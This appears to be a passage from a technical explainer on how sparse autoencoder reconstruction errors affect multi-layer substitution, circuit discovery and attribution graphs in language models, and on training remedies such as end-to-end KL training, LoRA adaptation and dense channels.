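The substitution experiments so far replaced the activation at one layer at a time, but describing a whole computation requires SAEs at many layers. Each SAE learns to reconstruct activations from the unmodified model. If an earlier SAE's reconstruction has replaced the residual stream, a later SAE receives an activation that the model computed from that imperfect reconstruction, and it may select different latents than it would for the original activation.

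Researchers can measure the damage in two ways. In *replacement from clean activations*, also called teacher forcing, they run the unmodified model and record its activations, and each SAE then encodes the recorded activation for its own layer. *Sequential replacement* uses a single run. The first SAE replaces its layer's activation with a reconstruction, the following layers compute with that reconstruction, and the next SAE encodes the activation they produce.

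The three-number example shows how the two can differ. The first SAE is the one from before, with x = (3, 2, 0.5) and k = 2. A second SAE, also with one latent per axis and k = 2, sits at a later layer. Suppose the layers in between add four times the third coordinate to that coordinate, so the later activation in the original model is (3, 2, 2.5). Suppose also that the model computes its output from the later activation as m = x₂ + x₃.

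| Where reconstructions replace activations | Later activation | m | Drop in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (3, 2, 2.5) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Earlier layer only | (3, 2, 0) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Later layer only | (3, 0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both, from clean activations | (3, 0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both, sequentially | (3, 2, 0) | 2 | 2.5 |

The later SAE drops the second coordinate of the clean activation. In the sequential run it receives (3, 2, 0), so it keeps the second coordinate and adds no error of its own. The two replacements together lower m by 2.5, although the reductions from making each one alone add up to 4.5.

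Replacing both layers' activations with reconstructions of the clean activations has the same effect as replacing only the later layer's. This also holds for ordinary residual-stream SAEs in a real transformer if the replacement covers every token position, because the last reconstruction overwrites everything the earlier ones changed. In that case, a score computed this way for several layers measures only the effect of the last reconstruction.

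### Training on what is new at each layer

Because the residual stream is a running sum, much of a later activation is information carried forward from earlier layers. SAEs trained separately at each layer all use latents to represent this information. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) proposed training each later SAE only on the part of the activation that an earlier layer doesn't predict. They call the result a residualized sparse autoencoder (ReSAE).

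They first fit a linear map with an offset from the activation x_a at one selected layer to the activation x_b at the next selected layer. The later SAE's training target is what the map misses:

r = x_b − (A x_a + c)

To reconstruct x_b, they apply the same map to the earlier reconstruction and add the later SAE's output r̂:

x̂_b = A x̂_a + c + r̂

With clean activations, the error at the later layer is therefore

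e_b = A e_a + (r − r̂)

The map carries the earlier error forward, and the later SAE adds its own error. In the toy example, A multiplies the third coordinate by five and predicts the later activation perfectly, so r is zero. But the first SAE dropped the 0.5, so the later reconstruction is missing 2.5. The later SAE can't restore that 2.5 because its target doesn't contain it.

Sequential replacement uses the same map, but the later SAE encodes the activation that arrives minus (A x̂_a + c). In the example, (3, 2, 0) arrives and the map predicts (3, 2, 0), so the later SAE receives zero, as it did in training, although the lost information is not recovered. On a real model, this works only to the extent that the earlier error spreads as the linear map predicts.

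Poduval and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, with and without this step. They used four layers of Pythia-1.4B with k from 40 to 320, and sets of four, five or seven layers of Gemma 2 9B with k = 160.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, Pythia | 0.823 to 0.902 | 0.780 to 0.864 |
| Rise in loss under sequential replacement, Gemma (nats) | 1.591 to 2.371 | 0.743 to 1.093 |
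| Accuracy of classifiers that use five latents, Pythia, k = 40 | 0.849 | 0.879 |

On Pythia, ReSAEs explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every k but preserved the loss better when all the SAEs received clean activations. At k = 320 the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. Under sequential replacement, ReSAEs beat ordinary SAEs only at k = 160 and 320. Poduval and colleagues suggest that when k is small, the SAEs can't encode enough of the residual, and the linear map can't make up for what they miss.

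On Gemma, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs in both modes and at every spacing between layers. They raised the loss by only 0.026 to 0.058 nats when reconstructing clean activations, but by at least 12 times as much when applied sequentially. Sequential use reduced the model's typical probability for the correct token to between a third and a half of its original value, compared with 9% to 20% for ordinary SAEs. An SAE that does little harm on clean activations can therefore be part of a set that does a great deal of harm when applied sequentially.

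Poduval and colleagues interpret the lower explained variance and lower loss together as evidence that ReSAEs concentrate on directions the next layers use. The number of latents may also contribute to the lower loss. The two methods have the same total number of latents across the layers, but a ReSAE reconstruction can draw on more of them at every layer after the first. At the fourth layer, it includes the mapped output of the three earlier SAEs, so it can draw on about four times as many latents as an ordinary reconstruction.

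Some independent evidence supports the idea that earlier SAEs can help later ones. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that linear maps from the outputs of earlier-layer SAEs reduced nonlinear error more than a better search for latents did.

ReSAEs did worse than ordinary SAEs on one editing test, spurious correlation removal, in which researchers ablate latents to make a classifier ignore an unwanted attribute while still detecting the intended one. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs had the higher average score in all eight combinations of k and ablation method. Poduval and colleagues suggest that ablating ReSAE latents at several layers at once also removes useful information.

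### Do the errors add up?

If the damage at each layer were independent, a researcher could predict the joint damage by adding up the single-layer results. Poduval and colleagues test this with a measure they call *overinteraction*:

OI = (rise in loss with all layers replaced) − (sum of the rises with each layer replaced alone)

A value of zero means that the joint damage equals the sum of the damage each SAE does alone. A positive value means that the joint damage is greater than that sum. This could happen if the model stores the same information in two places and needs only one of them, because either SAE alone could lose one copy harmlessly, but using both would lose both copies.

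Negative overinteraction means the joint damage is smaller than the sum. In the toy example, it is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2, because the model loses the third coordinate at the earlier layer, which changes what the later SAE discards. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs had large negative values, especially at low k. Several SAEs may be discarding the same information, which the model can lose only once. The loss also can't keep rising at the same rate once the predictions are poor.

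From k = 80 upwards, the overinteraction of ReSAEs was much closer to zero. This makes their joint effect easier to predict, but doesn't mean they do less damage. If replacing either of two layers' activations alone raises the loss by 0.6 nats and replacing both raises it by 1.2, the overinteraction is zero. If replacing either alone raises the loss by 1 nat and replacing both still raises it by 1.2, the overinteraction is −0.8, but the joint damage is the same. At k = 80 on Pythia, the effects of ReSAEs were closer to additive, but ReSAEs did not beat ordinary SAEs in sequential use.

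### Circuits with error nodes

Researchers can keep the error at every layer instead of discarding it, and measure how much the model depends on it. Marks and colleagues use their error nodes this way when they look for a *circuit*, a part of the model's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour.

In one of their tasks, the model chooses between "has" and "have" after a subject. They pair each sentence with one whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, such as "The teacher" with "The teachers". A node's importance is the change in the output m when the node takes its value from the partner sentence. Running the model once per node would be too slow, so they estimate this change from the gradient of m. They average the gradient over ten points between the two values because a single gradient is less accurate in early layers. Nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold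 form the circuit, and a similar calculation selects the connections between them.

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and measure the output m(C). The *faithfulness* of the circuit is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the full model's output and m(∅) is the output with every node set to its average. If these are 4 and 0, and the circuit gives 3, its faithfulness is 0.75.

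With latents as nodes, about 100 nodes were enough to explain most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 were enough for Gemma 2 2B. With neurons as nodes, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 nodes for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma. But the comparison favors the latents, because an error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes caused the severe drop described earlier and limited the best faithfulness that any circuit could reach, so adding more latents didn't compensate. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm.

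Ablating a few of the circuit's latents eliminated the model's performance on the task even when all the errors stayed in place, so neither the latents nor the errors are sufficient alone for this task. The SAEs used L1 penalties or JumpReLU, so the amount of damage may be different with top-k SAEs.

### What do the error nodes contribute?

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) followed up this result on Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". They also found that removing the residual stream's error nodes did far more damage than removing other error nodes.

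Kutsyk and colleagues noticed that faithfulness scores can become extreme when the model is unsure about the verb, because m(M) and m(∅) are then close together and the score is divided by their difference. For example, outputs of 0.3 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 0.6 for the tested circuit give a faithfulness of 4. They therefore kept only prompts with m(M) above 4, where the right verb form is at least 55 times as probable as the wrong one. This left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts and lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.833 to 0.526. The new average is close to a half because the circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

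They then tested whether the errors matter because later latents depend on them. At the last token, they set the residual stream's error nodes to their average values in all but the final two layers. Next, they restored some latents to their values from the unmodified run, starting with those with the largest estimated effect.

| Latents restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Top latent in layer 18 | No improvement |
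| Top 25 in layer 18 | Up to 0.6 |
| Top 25 in layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Top 3 in layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

Removing errors without restoring anything showed a similar pattern across layers. Removing them from four neighbouring layers did the most damage when those were layers 14 to 17. Removing only the errors from layer 18 onwards did very little. The final layer's error was an exception, because restoring latents never made up for its loss.

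Kutsyk and colleagues propose that the errors contain partly built features. According to their hypothesis of *cross-layer superposition*, the model computes some features in pieces over several layers. A residual-stream SAE may detect such a feature only when all the pieces are present, so the earlier pieces end up in the error. They first guessed that the errors were used to build a single latent for plural subjects in layer 18. Restoring that latent alone had no effect, so they rejected this version and now think several features in layers 18 and 19 may be involved.

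The errors could instead contain complete features that the SAEs missed. Kutsyk and colleagues find this less natural, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss features for something as common as verb agreement. But the restoration results fit both explanations, because a latent in layer 21 that already indicates the right verb form will help the model regardless of where that information came from. Kutsyk and colleagues planned to distinguish the two with a crosscoder, an SAE-like model whose latents span several layers, but too many of its latents stopped activating during training.

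A commenter on the post suggested a simpler explanation. The nonlinear part of the error, which may consist mostly of the SAE's own mistakes, might matter only because removing it gives later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive. Those layers would then fail to compute the important latents even if the error contained no information about the verb. One of the researchers replied that replacing an error node with its value from the partner sentence pushes the model towards the other verb form. An error without information about grammatical number wouldn't do that. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection, but both effects could still be present. Repeating the restoration test separately for the linear and nonlinear parts of the error would help distinguish them.

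Kutsyk and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect properties of a sentence, such as whether it contains "not", from the reconstruction error alone. These seemed to do better than classifiers trained on the whole activation, but the advantage disappeared with a better method of fitting the classifiers.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) builds a similar graph with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The latents use JumpReLU instead of top-k.

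A *replacement model* uses the transcoder's predictions in place of all the MLP outputs. Attention runs as usual, and nothing corrects the transcoder's errors. As in sequential replacement, the transcoder receives activations that its own earlier predictions have altered, so errors can compound from layer to layer.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. On the original model's activations, its normalised error averaged about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts where the original model gave the correct token a probability below 80%, but still ranked it first, so the test left out easy tokens. Attention outputs still came from the original model's attention layers, which makes this a milder intervention than replacing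 the whole residual stream at every layer.

To study one prompt, researchers can build a *local replacement model* that matches the original exactly on that prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, for every token and layer. They then add these differences back as constants. At the first layer, the prediction plus the difference equals the true MLP output, so the next layer receives its original input. The same holds at every later layer, so the model's final output is also unchanged.

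The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scale factors at their recorded values, which are the same values the model would compute on the unaltered prompt. Freezing them makes the effect of one latent on another's input linear, so the researchers can divide a latent's input exactly into contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the errors. The resulting map is called an *attribution graph*.

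The exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is good, since the constants would correct a bad one just as exactly. The more the graph depends on error nodes, the less useful it is for tracing influences. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a researcher can't trace an influence back past them.

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a *replacement score*, the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt through latents. In one example graph, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, so 39% of the influence began in error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the score on the same prompt was 0.37. A cross-layer latent can cover a step that the model repeats over several layers, which leaves fewer places where a missing latent interrupts the path from prompt to output. However, the graph may then skip steps that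 the original model takes.

In some cases, error nodes hide nearly all of the model's computation. When someone used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The local replacement model also matches the original only while its activations are left unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to activations in both models, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers the effects became less similar, especially in size, perhaps because the replacement model's normalisation was frozen. Predictions about individual latents were more accurate. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation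 of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model.

For their interventions, they usually compute the altered MLP outputs once and hold them fixed over a range of layers. They also describe recalculating the latents at each layer, which includes indirect effects within the range, but warn that repeated encoding and decoding often makes errors cascade.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits why the model attends to particular tokens. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally", but not that attention found the name because it followed the earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the marked option without explaining how the model determined that the option was correct.

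Later work has done more to extend the method than to remove the errors. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, builds attribution graphs for other models for which transcoders have been trained, and these graphs still include error nodes. Newer methods also trace what makes an attention head attend to a particular token. They work directly in the original model, so they avoid the reconstruction error that a replacement model would introduce.

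## Can training reduce the damage?

Ordinary SAE training doesn't account for how sensitive the later layers are to each error. Researchers can instead train the SAE to preserve the language model's output, or keep the SAE and adjust the model so that it works better with the reconstructions. They can also add a small dense channel beside the latents, or allow more latents. The first two remedies lower the loss under full substitution, but the result may no longer describe the computation the researcher set out to study.

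### Training the SAE on the output

In the three-number example, x = (3, 2, 0.5), k = 2 and the later layers compute m = 0.2x₁ + 4x₃. The SAE that minimises squared error drops the third coordinate, so m falls from 2.6 to 0.6. The second coordinate has no effect on m, so an SAE trained to preserve the output could drop it instead and return (3, 0, 0.5). Training would only have to shrink latent 2's encoder row until latent 3 ranked above it. The squared error would rise from 0.25 to 4 and the explained variance would fall from 98.1% to about 70%, but m would stay at 2.6.

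Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs in this way. They ran GPT-2 small on x and on x̂, compared the two sets of next-token probabilities, and passed the gradient back through the later layers to the SAE. The model's own weights stayed fixed. The loss was

L_e2e = KL + λ Σ |z_j|

The second term is the usual L1 penalty, because these were ReLU SAEs. A second version also compares the activations at later layers:

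L_e2e+ds = L_e2e + β/(N − l) Σ ‖â_i − a_i‖²

Here N is the number of layers, l is the SAE's layer, and the sum runs over the layers i between the SAE and the output. The original activation at layer i is a_i, and â_i is the activation the model computes there from x̂. Neither loss includes the reconstruction error e at the SAE's own layer.

The table gives the rise in cross-entropy loss, in nats, for SAEs with similar sparsity. The average number of active latents is in brackets.

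| Layer | Ordinary training | KL only | KL and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18) | 0.043 (19) | 0.039 (18) |
| 6 | 0.228 (43) | 0.099 (40) | 0.124 (37) |
| 10 | 0.202 (75) | 0.131 (62) | 0.144 (70) |

Training SAEs on the model's output roughly halved the damage at layers 2 and 6 and reduced it by about a third at layer 10. It also required fewer active latents for a similar rise in loss. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token to keep the rise to about 0.145 nats, while an SAE trained on KL divergence alone needed 28.

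Because training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, Braun and colleagues checked whether ordinary SAEs would catch up with more resources. Increasing the latents from 46,080 to 76,800 made no noticeable difference, and neither did doubling the training text.

### Does the model take a different route?

A low KL divergence shows that the model reaches nearly the same predictions, but it may reach them in a different way. In the example, the SAE could also preserve m by exaggerating the first coordinate:

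| Reconstruction | Squared error | m |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| (3, 0, 0.5) | 4 | 2.6 |
| (13, 2, 0) | 100.25 | 2.6 |

If the output depends only on m, the last two rows both have zero KL divergence. But (3, 0, 0.5) keeps the coordinate that the model uses, whereas (13, 2, 0) gets the right m through a coordinate that normally contributes little, so a researcher who studied the second SAE would learn something false about the model.

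Braun and colleagues added the later-layer term because of this worry. They compared three layer 6 SAEs with similar rises in loss. With the KL-only SAE, the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with the ordinary SAE. With the later-layer term, the errors in the last layers were almost the same as with the ordinary SAE.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because training minimised exactly that quantity. Comparing SAEs across random seeds is a more independent test. Two ordinary SAEs with different seeds learned similar decoder directions, as did two with the later-layer term, but two KL-only SAEs learned quite different ones. Many dictionaries seem to give nearly the right output, and KL divergence alone does little to select among them.

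Braun and colleagues also tested whether training with the later-layer term made latents harder to interpret. For about 200 latents per SAE, one language model wrote an explanation of each latent from five texts that activated it strongly, and another used the explanation to predict the latent's values. At similar sparsity, SAEs trained with the term scored the same as ordinary ones. At a similar rise in loss, they scored higher at layers 2 and 6, but they also had about half as many active latents there, which may explain some of the advantage.

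### A short final phase

End-to-end training takes more compute mainly because it needs the whole language model. An ordinary SAE can learn from stored activations, and several SAEs can share them. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen estimates the extra compute for six SAEs at a middle layer. The KL term takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which multiplies the compute needed to process the text by 4. Running the layers after the middle one doubles that, and processing the text separately for each of the six SAEs multiplies it by 6. Collecting the activations can therefore take up to 48 times as much compute.

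Karvonen therefore trained SAEs on squared error for most of the run and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 5% of a 500-million-token run. If only those tokens require 48 times the usual compute, the full run requires 0.95 + 0.05 · 48, or about 3.4 times the usual compute.

The loss in the final phase is

L = ½ (‖e‖² + α · KL), with α = ‖e‖² / KL

Training recomputes α for each batch so that the squared error and α · KL always have the same size. The ratio of squared error to KL divergence varied from about 50 to 1,000 between models and layers, so a fixed weight would have had to be chosen separately for each case. The gradient calculation has to treat α as a constant, because otherwise α · KL would equal the squared error and the KL divergence would drop out of the loss.

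This final phase closed 20 to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. On Gemma 2 2B, with top-k SAEs of about 65,000 latents, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At k = 20 it did worse and hadn't converged. At k = 160, ordinary training alone was about as good as full end-to-end training, so the KL term seems most useful when k is small.

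On the invented scaling curve used earlier, a loss increase of 0.2 nats reduced the model to the level of one trained with 11% of its compute. Halving the increase to 0.1 nats raises that figure to about 30%, so closing half of the gap can nearly triple the equivalent compute.

Some of the error was easy to correct. Instead of retraining all the SAE's weights, Karvonen tried changing them only by a rank-2 matrix, which can alter the weights along just two directions. This gave more than half of the full improvement. So did adding a small linear map or a small neural network after the SAE, but combining either of these with the final phase added almost nothing, so all the methods are probably correcting the same mistake. A small change in the decoder probably moves the remaining error out of the directions to which the output is most sensitive. The mistake can't be one that a better choice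 of latents would fix in terms of squared error, since *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a more careful search for latents barely reduced the nonlinear part of the error.

The weight changes are consistent with this. In the top-k SAEs, the decoder directions changed more than the encoder rows during the final phase, so a latent would still respond to much the same text as before but add a somewhat different vector to the reconstruction.

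Keeping the squared error in the loss also guards against the route through (13, 2, 0). When Karvonen trained on KL divergence alone, the loss on held-out text was nearly the same, but the squared error was much larger.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects on the usefulness of the latents. On the SAEBench tests, fine-tuned top-k SAEs got better at two tasks that involve ablating latents: spurious correlation removal and *targeted probe perturbation*, which checks whether ablating a concept's latents disrupts a classifier for that concept. They got worse at unlearning and at RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, can be changed without changing others, such as its language. Scores for ReLU SAEs changed more, with clear gains on RAVEL and on classification from single latents, and losses on spurious correlation removal.

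Karvonen suspected that SAEs trained end to end from the start did worse than ordinary ones on several of these tests because of the order of the data. An ordinary SAE is trained on shuffled activations from many texts, but the KL term requires whole passages, so each batch contains related tokens. Increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 made little difference, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although this was tested only in fine-tuning, not in a full training run. Karvonen also suggested that end-to-end SAEs might represent the model's computation more faithfully, and that the benchmark might give higher scores to latents that people find easy to interpret. This is hard to believe of SAEs trained on KL alone, because Braun and colleagues found that they were unstable across seeds.

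### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues left the SAE as it was and changed the language model. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps each weight matrix W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,304 rows and columns, it contains about 5.3 million numbers. With rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 74,000 numbers, or 1.4% as many. Training adjusts only A and B to minimise the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model running on reconstructions.

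The tests used Gemma Scope SAEs and varied their sparsity and size, the size of the language model, the rank of the adapters and the layer. Adaptation closed 30 to 55% of the gap in cross-entropy loss. It reached the same loss as training a new SAE end to end, but 3 to 20 times faster on Gemma 2 2B and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama 3.2 1B.

The adapters can go in every layer or only in those after the SAE. In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma 2 2B, with a top-k SAE at k = 80, adapters in every layer did slightly worse than the short final phase of KL training, and adapters only after the SAE did much worse. But adapters before the SAE change the activation x that the SAE receives. If the SAE has no fixed k, they can also lower the loss by making more latents active, which makes the code less sparse. Top-k prevents this because at most k latents can be active.

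The objection that the model has changed is stronger here than for end-to-end training, because the weights really are different. Suppose that in the training text x₃ is usually one sixth of x₁. The SAE drops x₃, but the adapted model can estimate it from x₁ by computing

m′ = (0.2 + 4/6) x₁ + 4x₃

On the reconstruction (3, 2, 0), m′ is 2.6, the same as in the original model, so by this measure the adapter has repaired all the damage. But ablating latent 1 now lowers m′ by 2.6, whereas the same ablation lowers m by 0.6 in the original model. In the adapted model, latent 1 also supplies the missing coordinate's contribution, so the experiment would overstate the latent's importance more than fourfold. The adapted model's prediction would also be wrong on a token where x₃ is −0.5 instead of 0.5, since it still gives 2.6 while the original model gives −1.4.

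Chen and colleagues report that adaptation improved several downstream measures without harming the model's general capabilities, even with several SAEs in place at once. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to use the adapted model, but it is weaker evidence that the adapted model computes its answers in the same way as the original, because different models can do equally well on a benchmark. A more direct check would be to ablate each latent in both models, keeping the reconstruction error in the original model, and compare the effects.

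An SAE trained on the output can also move part of one latent's role to another, for example by tilting d₁ towards the third axis. But this training leaves the original model unchanged, so a researcher can test any latent there with an error-preserving edit. If adapters have changed the model, results from the adapted model apply to the original only as far as someone has checked them there.

### A dense channel beside the latents

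Both of those remedies accept the SAE's basic form. A different idea is that some of the activation doesn't suit a sparse code at all and should have its own channel. The reconstruction then becomes

x̂ = b + UVx + Σ z_j d_j

V compresses the activation x to r numbers, where r is much smaller than the dimension of x, and U expands them back to that dimension. Unlike the latents, these r numbers are usually all nonzero. The training loss can still be the squared error. In the three-number example, a channel with r = 1 could carry the third coordinate on every token, leaving both latents for the other two.

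Deng and colleagues used r = 24 for the channel that reduced the number of dense latents on Gemma 2 2B. At that model's width of 2,304, the channel has about 110,000 weights, compared with about 75 million for an SAE with 16,384 latents. At the same sparsity, the channel also improved classification from a few latents and targeted probe perturbation for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

Their cross-entropy measurements, taken with the channel's content missing, show that the model depends on this content. They don't show how much less damage the combined reconstruction does than an ordinary one. Measuring that requires substituting each reconstruction and comparing the losses, preferably giving the ordinary SAE 24 more latents to make up for the 24 extra numbers.

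When Deng and colleagues ablated the 787 latents whose directions best matched the channel, the loss rose 2.9-fold, compared with 7.5-fold when they removed the channel's content. After they ablated 2,048 latents related to the topics of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, a classifier could still identify the topic about as well as before. Removing the channel's content reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to chance. An SAE apparently spreads this information so widely over its latents that ablating hundreds of them leaves much of it in place. A researcher who ablated a single latent and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

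The benefit of changing the design in this direction seems to depend on the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard top-k SAEs with a variant, the bypass SAE, on nine models. The variant reduced unexplained variance from 0.316 to 0.212 on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 0.247 to 0.233 on Llama 3.1 8B. The improvement was smaller still on the other seven models, including Gemma 2 2B. These figures measure reconstruction, not the effect on the model's predictions.

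With a dense channel, part of the explanation is no longer sparse. The channel's 24 numbers are active together on nearly every token, and there is no reason to expect each of them to mean something on its own. Whether this reduces interpretability depends on how the SAE would have represented the same content without the channel. If it would have used dense latents that nobody can interpret, the channel only makes the problem more explicit.

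### More latents, or a larger k

The simplest remedy is to give the SAE more latents, which leaves fewer features without a direction. However, the fit for GPT-4 suggests that part of the error hardly shrinks as latents are added, and Braun and colleagues saw no gain from going beyond 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small.

A larger dictionary can also learn latents that are too specific. A single latent for dogs, for example, might split into one for each breed. Braun and colleagues found signs that ordinary training encourages such splitting. The cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.17 higher in their ordinary SAEs than in end-to-end SAEs trained only on KL divergence, and 0.04 higher than in end-to-end SAEs whose training also included later layers.

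Features that form a hierarchy cause another problem, feature absorption. Suppose one feature means "animal" and another means "dog", so every token with the dog feature also has the animal feature. An SAE with a separate latent for each would use two of its k active latents on every dog. If the dog latent instead points along the sum of both features, the SAE needs only one and can use the other for something else. This improves the reconstruction, but the animal latent no longer activates on dogs, so someone who used it to detect animals would miss them for no visible reason. According to *A is for Absorption* (2024), absorption happens even if all the underlying features are linear and sparse. Adding latents doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, and it leaves room for more specific latents like the one for dogs.

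Raising k has a less predictable effect on interpretability. It reduces the pressure to economise on active latents, and when k is too small, it also reduces the mixing of features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described. But the simple explanations that Gao and colleagues generated accounted for more of the model's behaviour when k was smaller. Raising k from 50 to 200 also gives a researcher four times as many latents to consider for each token, many of them with small values. If k is too small for both fidelity and interpretability, raising it improves both, but past some point only the reconstruction improves.

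### Is a faithful reconstruction necessary?

Researchers disagree about how much this damage matters. Braun and colleagues argue that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it is right to train SAEs directly for this, even though a measure can lose its value once people optimise for it. Others see an SAE as a tool for finding features, which can identify a direction the model uses for French text even if its reconstructions are not good enough to replace the activations.

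The second view is strongest when the reconstruction never enters the model, as in steering with an error-preserving edit. The result then depends on the latent's direction and the strength of the edit, so a better reconstruction would help only if the same training also found better directions.

There is only weak evidence that reducing the loss gap improves an SAE's performance on other tests. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs recovered less of the loss than TopK SAEs but did better on most of the other tests. Karvonen's fine-tuning removed up to half of the loss gap, but it raised some of the top-k SAEs' other scores and lowered others. The dense channel improved classification, but it may have done so by freeing latents from content that didn't suit them, regardless of its effect on the loss.

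Interpretability predicts steering only weakly, even though it should be closer to usefulness than reconstruction error is. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The SAEs used five designs, including TopK and BatchTopK, and averaged from about 50 to 820 active latents. To score interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe a latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. To score steering, they added the latent's direction to the activation and had a language model judge whether the answer mentioned the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

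Kendall's coefficient between the rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by usefulness for steering was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings put every pair of SAEs in the same order, −1 if they always disagree, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.30 means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

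The relationship also depended on sparsity. The coefficient was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents, 0.35 at 80 and 0.18 at 160. It was slightly negative at 520 and 820, though these estimates are imprecise because there were only 15 SAEs at each level. If k is large, a high interpretability score may therefore be weak evidence that the latents are good for steering.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by amplifying each one, measuring how much this changed the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens, and keeping those with the largest effects. Steering scores were on average 53% higher than with the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. For steering, the choice of latents seems to matter more than the choice of SAE. The study didn't compare steering with reconstruction error, so more faithful SAEs could still steer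 better, but the results give little reason to expect that a better average score of any kind will identify the most useful latents.

The second view is much harder to defend for circuits, where error nodes contain whatever the latents miss. Karvonen expects KL training to be most useful for circuits, because smaller error nodes would leave less of the computation unexplained, but did not test this. A test would also have to show that the importance has moved to latents that the original model relies on, since in the example with LoRA it moved to the wrong latent.
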